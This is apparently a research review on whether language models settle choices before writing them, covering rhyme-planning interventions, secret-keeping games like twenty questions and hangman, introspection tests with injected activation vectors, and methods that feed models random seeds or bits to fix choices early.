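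The two studies tested backward planning differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model complete the second line again. It supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have made that rhyme more likely. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, so the model could use it to find a rhyme whatever the second line said. This would hide a modest effect of the second line's other words.

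Steering the last word of the first line is also close to changing the prompt. The second line has to rhyme with that word, so altering its activations may make the model rhyme with a different word. The line break is a better place to look for a choice the model has formed from the prompt. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

*Where's the Plan?* reports a similar contrast after replacing all the activations at one position and one layer with those from a prompt with a different rhyme. It used 20 samples for each of five pairs of prompts. At the line break in Gemma 3 27B, the replacement produced the other prompt's rhyme in 63% of samples, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B it had almost no effect, although probes could predict the coming rhyme from the same activations. Those two models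 kept using the last word of the first line during generation. The probe results alone would have suggested that all three models had a plan.

Jacopin's tests on four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters show how strong steering can be mistaken for a change of plan. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting "around" at the line break put that word first in the next line in 703 of 720 samples but hardly changed the rhyme. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still ended on the prompt's own rhyme. Steering had changed the next token, and the model then continued as before. If the prompt had stopped just before the rhyme, the same steering would have appeared to control the rhyme.

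Jacopin also replaced all of Gemma 2 2B's activations at the line break, at every layer, with those from another prompt, so the test didn't require finding the right feature. The other prompt's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The test could have detected a rate of about 1.4%. Jacopin concludes that these small models show no sign of the plan reported in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but doesn't conclude that the original finding is wrong.

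### A stricter test

The rhyme experiments fix two weaknesses of the tool-calling study, because they alter one position and sample many outputs. But their prompts indicate what the rhyme should be, much as the earlier review in Zur's prompts indicated the sentiment. To study a choice that the user has left open, a researcher could combine the same kind of intervention with a measured outcome distribution:

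1. Run a prompt, such as the request for a Harbour Grill review, several hundred times and estimate the probability of a hostile review.
2. Find a second prompt that differs as little as possible but has a very different probability.
3. Replace the first prompt's activations at its last token with the second prompt's, and leave every later position alone.
4. Sample as many reviews again and report the change in probability.
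5. Repeat the replacement with activations from a prompt that has the same probability as the first. This should change nothing.
6. Repeat the comparison with the first word of the review held fixed.

Replacing activations with ones from real runs avoids the exaggerated strengths used in the steering studies. Moderate effects are easy to miss with too few samples. A rise from 50% to 60% is only about 1.4 standard errors with 100 reviews in each condition, but about 2.9 with 400.

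Fixing the first word controls for the effect that Jacopin found. If the replacement raises the probability of "Sadly" from 50% to 90% in the "Sadly" model, about 88% of the reviews will be hostile. Suppose the researcher then makes every review open with "Finally". If the replacement acted only through the first word, the hostile share will fall back to 3%. If the share stays well above 3%, the altered activations are also affecting later tokens, so they carry information about the sentiment beyond the choice of first word.

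The meaning of a successful replacement depends on the starting probability of the choice. If the original prompt gives 50% hostile reviews, the replaced activations influence the odds of a choice still left to sampling. If it gives 2% and the replacement raises this to nearly the second prompt's rate, those activations help to settle the sentiment in ordinary runs. A replacement that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the network can use the rest of the prompt again at every token, as Qwen3-32B does when it rhymes.

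## Games with a secret, and asking the model what it intended

In a guessing game, the model says early on that it has picked something, but it doesn't have to reveal the pick until many turns later. Researchers can use this delay to test whether it had picked anything.

### Twenty questions

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) discusses the game of twenty questions. Suppose a chatbot agrees to think of an object, answers the user's yes-or-no questions and, when the user gives up, says the object was a guitar. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits the same answers, such as a canoe. Shanahan and colleagues argue that this couldn't happen if the model had really thought of an object at the start.

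In their account, the model keeps every object that fits the answers so far "in superposition", meaning that it has a probability distribution over those objects. Each answer rules out some of them, and the reveal draws one from the rest. They also describe a chatbot's character as a range of possible characters that narrows during the conversation. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a version of the game for students and compares it to the physicist John Archibald Wheeler's "surprise" version, in which the players never agree on an object. Each player can answer freely as long as some object still fits all the answers.

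One objection, from a LessWrong discussion titled *there is no one there*, is that people also forget their number or switch to another during the questioning, so a changed reveal doesn't prove that there was no first choice. This objection doesn't apply to a standard language model, because both reveals start from the same activations, so nothing in the network could have made the guitar the secret in one game and the canoe the secret in the other.

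However, this only rules out a choice that differs between runs with the same text. If the model names a guitar in 98 of 100 reveals, the prompt and the answers have settled the object, so "superposition" is misleading. Researchers have to measure how open the choice is for each prompt. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network explicitly represents the possible objects. Their distribution describes what the model would say if asked, and a network could produce it without representing any object before the reveal.

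### Eight objects left

Suppose there are 64 possible objects and each of three answers rules out half of those remaining, leaving eight. The user then regenerates the reveal ten times from the same point.

| How the model produces the reveal | Chance that two reveals match | Average number of different objects in ten reveals | Chance that all ten match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a stored choice | 100% | 1 | 100% |
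| Draws afresh, all eight equally likely | 12.5% | 5.9 | 1 in 134 million |
| Draws afresh, one object at 65% and seven at 5% | 44% | 3.8 | 1.3% |
| Draws afresh, one object at 93% and seven at 1% | 87% | 1.7 | 48% |

Regenerating the reveal ten times easily distinguishes a stored choice from a draw among equally likely objects, but not from a draw with a strong favourite. Replaying the whole game can help with the second case. If the model stores a random choice at the start of each game, the object will vary between games but stay the same when the user regenerates the reveal within one game. If the model instead draws at the reveal, a favourite will come up about equally often in replays and regenerations, provided the questions and answers are the same.

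The user could instead ask about each object in a separate copy of the conversation, with questions such as "Is it the guitar?" and "Is it the canoe?" A model with a stored choice says yes exactly once. If a model without a stored choice says yes to each object with a probability of one in eight, it also averages one yes per set of eight questions, but it says yes exactly once in only 39% of sets. It rejects all eight objects in 34% of sets and accepts more than one in 26%.

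### Secret numbers

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. They inserted a reply confirming that the model had done so. Then they asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on up to 10, repeating each question 200 times, always in a fresh copy of the conversation. If a model stores a number and answers honestly, the fractions of yes answers for the ten numbers should add up to 1.

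For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05. Seven of them never answered yes to any number in 2,000 trials. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models answer no because any single guess is probably wrong, which makes sense for an onlooker but not for the player who chose the number.

A total near 1 doesn't show that a model has stored a number, since the memoryless model in the eight-object example also averages one yes. The total was 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.085 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. At the default temperature of 1, GPT-4o answered yes to 7 in 60.5% of trials, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. At temperature 0.1, it answered yes to 7 in 89.5% of trials and almost never to anything but 6 or 7. The total rose to 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and fell to almost zero when it was 1 to 40, whereas answers based on a stored number would have kept it near 1 in both cases.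 These changes count against one possible explanation for the 7s, that the model had made a choice which the prompt had nearly settled, 7 being a popular "random" number among people too.

The study included models that reason in writing before they answer, such as DeepSeek-R1, whose total was 0.64. Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning doesn't solve the problem. But their inserted reply replaced the turn in which a model could have written down a number, so the model began reasoning only when asked about a specific number.

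A second game tested whether models' answers stay consistent. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had to think of an object and answer up to 250 comparisons, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. A model failed a game when no object on a list of 60 fitted all its answers. GPT-4o mini failed all 200 games, after 41 questions on average, and GPT-4o completed 13.5% of its games. The "superposition" of remaining objects can therefore become empty while the model keeps answering as if it had one in mind.

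Huang and colleagues blame the contradictions on the lack of a stored object, but their control suggests that this is a small part of the problem. GPT-4o completed only 21% of games when they told it at every question which object it had chosen, and 27.5% when they also gave it the correct rankings of the objects. Most of the contradictions must therefore come from errors in the comparisons.

### A secret that seems to drift

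Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tracked a model's supposed secret through a guessing game. One model secretly picked one of ten numbers or objects, and a second model asked it yes-or-no questions. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had picked. They called a change in the answer from one turn to the next "drift". Most models ran at temperature 0, so sampling didn't cause their drift.

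| Model | Drift per turn, numbers | Numbers, with reasoning | Drift per turn, objects | Objects, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | not tested | 23% | not tested |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 29% | 11% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 54% | 38% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 71% | 12% | 33% |

Luo and colleagues interpret the reported item as the model's internal belief and conclude that its goals shift during the conversation. Shkolnikov objects that there may have been no belief to shift. Each question about the secret lengthens the prefix and can change the probabilities. If option 3 has a probability of 11% and option 7 has 10.5%, one more turn can easily reverse their order. At temperature 0, the reported secret then changes from 3 to 7. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for cases where researchers take a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice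 existed earlier.

To test this, Shkolnikov gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B a list of ten numbered options with the instruction "Secretly choose one of them. Do not reveal it. Respond only with DONE." The experiment's software wrote "DONE" itself, so every run was identical up to that point. When asked later which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten, and repeated questions produced drift much like that in Luo and colleagues' study.

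In another version, the system prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8. The models gave option 8 about 99.9% of the probability, and the drift almost disappeared. In a third version, Shkolnikov let sampling pick an option and left it in the conversation. Later answers matched it about 99% of the time. Both models can therefore stick to a secret choice reliably once it is in the text. The wide spread of answers in the first version also suggests that the prompt hadn't made any one option a clear favourite, which identical activations alone wouldn't have shown.

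Steadier reports don't necessarily mean that a secret exists, either. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B to keep its reported probabilities close to those it gave at the start of the game. The reports then drifted in 14% of turns, down from 37%. But a model that checked the dialogues found contradictory answers in all of them, both before and after training, so the answers still didn't follow from a single secret.

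### Hangman and private notes

In hangman, the host picks a secret word and shows where each correctly guessed letter appears. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that sees only the public conversation cannot host the game properly. Suppose the board shows "_AT", the word could still be "cat" or "hat", and the player guesses C. The host must fill in the C if the secret word is "cat" but reject it if the word is "hat". The conversation is identical in both cases, so the model gives the same probabilities for its reply and cannot be right in both.

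The paper presents this as an impossibility theorem, but the proof assumes that the same conversation can occur with different secret words. A model that picked "cat" every time would be a perfectly consistent host with no private memory, although regular opponents would soon learn the word. The theorem therefore rules out a secret that varies between games with the same text, but allows one that the prompt determines.

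Models that reason before replying can write the word in their private reasoning. This puts the choice into the prefix, where every later token can depend on it. Sampling still picks the word, but at the start of the game rather than at the reveal. Shanahan and colleagues suggested this remedy in a footnote, along with writing the object in code in the visible conversation.

The remedy works only if the software keeps the reasoning, but standard chat interfaces discard it after each turn. When Baldelli and colleagues played hangman with Gemini 3 in November 2025, the summary of its reasoning showed it choosing "GALAXY". When the player asked for an A on the next turn, Gemini 3 replied that the word had no A, and its reasoning was now based on the word "JUNGLE".

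The researchers ran a systematic test with hangman and a medical training game in which the model plays a patient with a secret condition. After four turns, they split the conversation into copies. In one copy they asked for the secret. In the others they took five candidates that fitted the game so far, including the revealed secret, and asked whether each was the secret. A model passed if it confirmed the revealed secret and rejected the other four. The table gives the percentage of 50 games that each model passed at temperature 0.3.

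| Game and what the model could see | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Hangman, plus all earlier reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Hangman, plus short private notes | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Patient, conversation only | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Patient, plus all earlier reasoning | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| Patient, plus short private notes | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

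A model that randomly said yes to each candidate with 20% probability would pass 8% of games, so the hangman scores without private text are about what guessing would produce. The notes, which the model rewrote after every turn, were typically under 100 tokens long, while the full reasoning was about ten times as long. Qwen3 32B did badly as the patient even with notes. Its most common failure in that game was naming the condition in the public conversation.

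Four memory systems that store and retrieve pieces of the conversation generally helped little. In one hangman game, Mem0 retrieved the letters the player wanted to guess and the number of lives, but not the secret word, which nobody had written down.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

These games show that a model's account of an earlier choice can be made up on the spot. Research at Anthropic suggests that some such accounts do depend on earlier activations. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models can tell words they intended from words that someone else put in their mouths:

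1. The prompt shows a sentence, such as one about a crooked painting, and asks what word comes to mind.
2. The researcher writes the model's answer for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread".
3. The user asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model usually replies that it was an accident.
4. The researcher repeats the exchange, but adds a vector for "bread" to the model's activations while it reads the sentence, before the inserted answer.
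5. The model now tends to say that it meant to say "bread", and often invents a reason.

Lindsey made the vector by recording the activations for a request to talk about bread and subtracting the average for 100 other words. The test used 50 pairs of sentences and words, and another Claude model judged the replies. As one control, Lindsey added the vector for an unrelated word. In another, Lindsey added the right vector only after the inserted answer, during the user's question, which had no similar effect. The reply therefore seems to depend on what the activations contained before the word appeared.

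The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and weaker in many of the other models. Lindsey compared the models by the largest effect found at any layer and steering strength, which tends to overstate its size because the best of many noisy results is partly luck. In a related test, the researchers told the model that they might inject a "thought" and asked if it noticed one. Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in only about 20% of trials, even at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

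Lindsey stresses that these abilities are unreliable and depend heavily on context. The experiments used only a few prompts, models never encounter injected vectors in ordinary use, and a vector may carry meanings besides the intended one. The models may also have invented the reasons they gave for their words, even when the basic report was accurate. Lindsey thinks several narrow mechanisms are a more likely explanation than a general ability to observe one's own thoughts.

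It is also unclear what "intended" means here. Lindsey suggests that the model may check whether the word was likely, given its earlier prediction of what would come next. Adding the "bread" vector would make "bread" seem more likely, so the model would accept it. This check would use earlier activations, but it wouldn't show that the model had chosen the word before sampling. If "bread" and "butter" had been equally likely, the check would presumably accept whichever was sampled. The vector might also make the sentence itself seem to be about bread. Lindsey checked that the models could still copy the sentence correctly, which makes a gross misreading unlikely but doesn't rule out a subtler change in what the models associate with the sentence.

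### Why a model's own report is weak evidence

A model writes its report from a prefix that already contains the outcome and a question about it. When Shkolnikov asked the models why they had chosen an option that sampling had picked, their explanations fitted that option. A model can easily produce a plausible reason from the text alone, so the reason may not describe anything that happened before the option was sampled. Reports made in advance can also be poor. For example, the models asked to predict the length of their own responses could barely do so.

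A model's denial that it has a secret word is no more reliable than its claim to have one. After the hangman games, Baldelli and colleagues asked three commercial chatbots to admit that they didn't "have" a secret word, and all of them eventually did. GPT-5.1 said that its claim to be thinking of a word had been "role-play, not an actual stored state". This was correct, but the question was leading. The evidence for it is that the software had kept no word, which would be true whatever the model said.

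A version of Lindsey's test could show whether a model's reports about longer texts reflect anything more than likelihood. Suppose the model whose Harbour Grill reviews open with "Sadly" or "Finally" with equal probability has written a hostile review. A researcher asks whether, before it began, it meant to write a hostile one. The researcher then swaps in a favourable review from another run of the same prompt and asks whether the model meant to write a favourable one. Since the activations at the end of the prompt are the same in both runs, the model cannot have chosen a different sentiment in each before writing. If it claims to have intended whichever review it is shown, its reports cannot be evidence of a choice made before the first word. If reports reflect how likely each sentiment was, the model that praises the restaurant 98 times out of 100 should deny having intended an inserted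 hostile review.

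## Models trained to make a random choice first

In a standard model, the activations at the end of the prompt can't contain a choice that differs between runs. They can if the model receives random numbers before it starts to write. One set of numbers could commit it to a favourable review of the Harbour Grill and another to a hostile one, so the sentiment would vary between runs but still be fixed before the first word. Researchers have built such models mainly to get better or more varied text, but the models are also useful for comparison because the source of the random choice is known.

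### Random bits inside the network

Fleuret designed the Free Transformer in response to the argument that an ordinary decoder chooses only tokens. It adds random numbers halfway through the network:

1. The first half of the layers processes the prefix as usual.
2. The program draws 16 random bits for the current position, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.
3. A small trained layer converts the bits into a list of numbers as long as the activations.
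4. The next layer adds these numbers to the information it reads from that position.
5. The remaining layers compute the token probabilities, and the sampler draws a token.

If the bits were also random during training, they would have no relation to the training text, and the network would learn to ignore them. Fleuret therefore trains an *encoder*, an extra part that reads the complete text and produces bits that depend on it. Given a negative film review, the encoder might produce bits that mark it as negative, and the rest of the network would learn to write negative reviews when it receives those bits. The encoder shares the first half of the network and has only one layer of its own, so it adds about 3% to the computation.

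The encoder could copy the whole text into the bits. The network would then predict its training data perfectly but fail when the bits were random. To prevent this, Fleuret limits how much information the bits can carry. The amount is zero if the encoder leaves all 16 bits at even odds, and 16 bits if it fixes them all. Training penalises only the amount above a threshold at each position. With a threshold of half a bit, for example, the encoder can make one bit take a particular value 89% of the time and leave the other 15 at even odds. This allows 100 bits of information over a 200-token review, although recording whether the review is favourable or hostile takes only one.

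### What the bits controlled

Fleuret first tested the design on artificial texts. Each text was a row of 64 underscores, with a run of eight at a random position replaced by copies of one letter. Every character then had a 1 in 16 chance of becoming an exclamation mark. The prompt contained the letter. Fleuret trained small models with four different thresholds, then generated some texts with new bits for each text and others with the same bits.

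| Threshold per token | Total for 64 characters | What the bits controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 bit | 1 bit | Very little, as in an ordinary model |
| 1/8 bit | 8 bits | The position of the letters |
| 1 bit | 64 bits | The position and the exclamation marks |
| 8 bits | 512 bits | The whole text, and generation failed |

The bit totals explain this pattern. Specifying which of 57 places the letters start in takes 5.8 bits, and specifying the exclamation marks takes about 22 more. With a threshold of 1/8 bit, texts generated from the same bits had the letters within a few characters of the same place, but their exclamation marks differed. With 8 bits per token, the network relied on the encoder for everything, so random bits produced scattered letters.

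A network can therefore learn to use random bits to choose a high-level attribute while token sampling fills in the details. But the test doesn't show that the network chose where the letters start before it generated the first character. Each character has its own bits, and the network can use only those it has reached. The bits at character 30 might determine whether the letters start there, and texts that share all their bits would still have the letters in the same place. Keeping only the prompt's bits and redrawing the others would show how early the choice occurs.

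### Results at a larger scale

Fleuret also trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens, one standard and one with random bits and a threshold of half a bit. The table shows eight of the sixteen benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Standard | Free Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.592 | 0.623 |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 0.707 | 0.748 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.321 | 0.331 |
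| Programming (HumanEval+) | 0.268 | 0.299 |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 0.799 | 0.799 |
| Easy science questions (ARC) | 0.721 | 0.711 |
| Reading, high-school level (RACE) | 0.473 | 0.463 |
| Trivia (TQA) | 0.583 | 0.577 |

Scores rose on eight of the sixteen benchmarks and stayed level or fell on the rest, though the largest gains were much bigger than the largest losses. Fleuret used training settings tuned for the standard model, which may understate the benefit. But the paper reports only one result for each model, and earlier results were erratic. After 200 billion tokens, the standard model scored 0.356 on CSQA, while the Free Transformer scored 0.292 with a threshold of 1/4 bit, 0.450 with 1/2 bit, 0.346 with 1 bit and 0.324 with 2 bits. Fleuret chose the 1/2-bit threshold for the longer run after seeing these scores.

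The benchmarks also reveal little about early choices, because most of their questions have one right answer. Film reviews were Fleuret's motivating example, but the paper doesn't test sentiment. One could test it by drawing several sets of bits and generating a hundred reviews with each. If some sets gave 98 favourable reviews and others gave two, the bits would be fixing the sentiment. If every set gave about fifty, the sentiment would still depend on token sampling.

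Related designs put the random values elsewhere. In *Latent Thought Models with Variational Bayes Inference-Time Computation*, Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) guide the decoder with "latent thought vectors" that have their own probability distribution. *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) describes a network that samples a local random state inside each modified block. This is further from making a single choice about the whole text.

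### A random string before each example

*Seed-conditioning* supplies randomness through the input text, without changing the network's design. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) put a meaningless string, usually ten random capital letters, before every training example. After training, they gave the model new strings and decoded greedily, so any difference between outputs came from the string.

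One of their four tasks, *sibling discovery*, uses an invented family tree with five parents and 500 children each. The model sees triplets of two siblings followed by their parent and has to produce new ones. In a small example, parent X has the children b, c, h and i, and parent Y has d, e, f and g. The training data contain four triplets: (g, f, Y), (e, d, Y), (h, c, X) and (b, i, X). Suppose the model then writes eight:

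| Output | Verdict |
|---|---|
| b, f, Y | Wrong, not siblings |
| b, i, X | Copied from training |
| e, d, Y | Copied from training |
| e, d, X | Wrong parent |
| X, i, b | Wrong order |
| b, c, X | Counts |
| e, g, Y | Counts |
| e, g, Y | Duplicate |

The *algorithmic creativity* score is the number of different outputs that are correct and absent from the training data, divided by the total number of outputs. Here it is 2/8.

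Nagarajan and colleagues chose this task because the parent comes last in the text but is natural to pick first. A model that picks the parent first needs to learn only 2,500 parent-child links, while one that goes straight from the first sibling to the second has to learn about 1.25 million sibling pairs. They argue that ordinary training encourages the second approach because the parent is easy to predict once both siblings are in the text, so training does little to teach the model to choose it earlier.

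### Seeds compared with temperature

With seeds, even greedy decoding produced varied and correct outputs. On Gemma 2B, a small Google model, seed-conditioning gave the highest creativity scores. The same model trained without seeds scored almost zero under temperature sampling, because it kept producing much the same output. Longer seeds worked better than shorter ones. In a smaller GPT-2 model, seeds made the outputs on sibling discovery more diverse but did little to reduce copying from the training data.

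The advantage was less clear on the small GPT-2 model. On sibling discovery and a similar task, seeds helped only when the sampler was restricted to the 50 most probable tokens, a common default. Without a seed, every run starts from the same prefix, so this restriction allows only 50 different first tokens for 2,500 children. Adding a seed changes which 50 are available. On these two tasks, seed-conditioning may have outperformed temperature sampling only because the restriction limited the unseeded runs.

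Seeds didn't make news summaries more diverse either, perhaps because writing a good summary involves few choices. They also didn't help diffusion models, which fill in a whole text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right.

### Does the seed select a plan?

Nagarajan and colleagues measured the model's outputs but not its activations. They conjecture that a seed lets the model settle on one idea and work it out, whereas a model without a seed has to work with many ideas at once to compute probabilities that cover them all. A seed may also help the model coordinate several decisions in advance. They say they don't understand why arbitrary strings provide useful randomness.

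Sibling discovery can't confirm this conjecture. If each child has one parent, as in the example, the first child already determines the parent. A seed could select the first child, and the model could continue from there without representing the parent first. A better test would be to give some children two parents, then fix the first child and change only the seed. If the seed's influence ended with the first child, the second sibling would come from the same family each time.

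Random text also changes the output of models without this training. *Jagged Judges* (2026) describes adding a 64-character random string to a model's instructions and asking the model to ignore it. Under greedy decoding, this varied the outputs about as much as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. *Moir* (2026) reports that OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, started from an empty prompt, began more than 52% of its texts with the same formatting marker. When one random token came first, the most common opening token appeared only 0.66% of the time.

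Variation between seeds is weak evidence of a plan, because an irrelevant string may only change which of several almost equally likely tokens the model picks. It is harder to explain how Nagarajan and colleagues' models produced varied, correct and new outputs from seeds unrelated to the task.

### Asking an ordinary model to use a random string

An ordinary model can also generate the string itself. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, told models to write a random string and then use it to make their choice. The models often added up the characters' numerical codes and took the remainder after division. For the string "k7Q", the codes 107, 55 and 81 add up to 243. Dividing by 2 leaves a remainder of 1, which could stand for tails.

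This works even if the characters are not very random. Suppose each code is even 60% of the time, independently of the others. The sum of n codes is then even with probability

½ + ½ × 0.2ⁿ

which is 60% for one character, 50.4% for three and almost exactly 50% for ten. A small bias in each of many word choices adds up to a large bias in a review's sentiment, but here the biases cancel.

Without the string, models were poor at following stated odds. When Misaki and Akiba asked GPT-4o for heads 30% of the time and tails 70%, its score was exactly what a model would get by answering tails in all 1,000 runs. On a fair coin, DeepSeek-R1's score corresponded to a split of about 76 to 24. With the string, its distance from the target fell from 36.1 to 3.0, where 0 is a perfect match. A true random number generator scored 1.9, since 100 flips seldom split evenly. The method is less reliable in models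 with fewer than about 8 billion parameters, which may get the arithmetic wrong. It also fails if a model uses only the string's first character and that character is nearly always the same.

The randomness still comes from ordinary token sampling, but the model makes the choice before the answer begins. If odd and even codes are equally likely, the chance of heads stays at 50% until the last character of the string and then jumps to 0 or 100%, assuming the model adds correctly. Resampling would identify that meaningless character as the forking token. A probe at the same point might not detect the choice, because the model may not have computed the sum yet.

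Misaki and Akiba also tried putting a random string in the prompt. This improved the results too, but when the target odds were uneven, it helped less than a string the model wrote itself. When the string is in the prompt, the prompt determines the choice before the model writes anything, and the choice still varies from run to run because the string does.

### Rolling dice and writing tags

*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a random number generator to make the high-level choices. The model names the decisions that will shape a text and lists options for the first one. The generator picks an option, and the model lists options for the next decision given that pick. For a restaurant review, the first decision could be the verdict and, if the verdict is negative, the second could be what went wrong. The model then writes a text that fits all the picks.

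The outputs stayed diverse even under greedy decoding. When Claude Opus 4.8 picked from its own lists instead, its diversity score on open-ended chat questions fell from 10.6 to 5.3, because it tended to choose options near the middle. The score estimates how many distinct answers of adequate quality a set contains.

When dice make the choice, the model only carries it out, as with a prompt that asks for a hostile review.

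Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, trained models to first write short tags stating their choices of things like topic, setting and sentiment. The models learned the tags from a broad collection of texts. When the researchers later trained the models to follow instructions, they excluded nearly all the tags from the training objective so that the narrower examples would not reduce the tags' variety.

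The largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, wrote stories with an average entropy of 8.30 across eight attributes, compared with 6.88 for a model with standard training. When the researchers made the tag-trained model skip the tags, its average entropy fell to 7.01. Almost all the extra variety therefore depended on writing the tags out. But this model had learned to write tags before every response, so its behaviour without them may not be typical of models that never used tags.

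### When ordinary models choose too firmly

In a 2026 conference talk, *The Creative Limits of Next-token Prediction*, Raghunathan cites seed-conditioning in arguing that ordinary next-token models are "fundamentally myopic". But better results from models trained to make a random choice first don't show that ordinary models never make such a choice early. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, seemed to prepare possible rhymes before it began a line of verse. Nagarajan and colleagues' argument is about how much data a model needs to learn a task, and they expect ordinary training's disadvantage to shrink with more data.

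An early random choice may even help because, without it, the model picks the same option too consistently. Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, trained models on a number puzzle with two search strategies. One follows a single line of attack as far as it will go, and the other explores several in parallel. Even when the training data contained equal numbers of both, the models used the same strategy in nearly all their attempts at many of the puzzles. The prompt largely determined the strategy, and the preferred one differed between puzzles.

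Wu and colleagues then trained a model with a prefix for each of two strategies and split the attempts evenly between them. Suppose only one strategy can solve a puzzle, it succeeds in 20% of the attempts that use it, and the ordinary model uses it 5% of the time. The ordinary model has about a 10% chance of solving the puzzle in ten attempts. If the prefixes assign five of the ten attempts to the right strategy, the chance rises to 67%, because they override the ordinary model's overly consistent choice of the other strategy.

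Researchers could also use models with a known random choice to check the methods they use on ordinary models. If a Free Transformer's bits fixed the sentiment of its reviews, researchers would know that the choice was present in the activations before the first word. They could then test whether a probe detects it there, and whether an interchange intervention transfers it to another run of the same prompt. If a method missed a known choice, its failure to find one in an ordinary model would be only weak evidence that the model hadn't made one.
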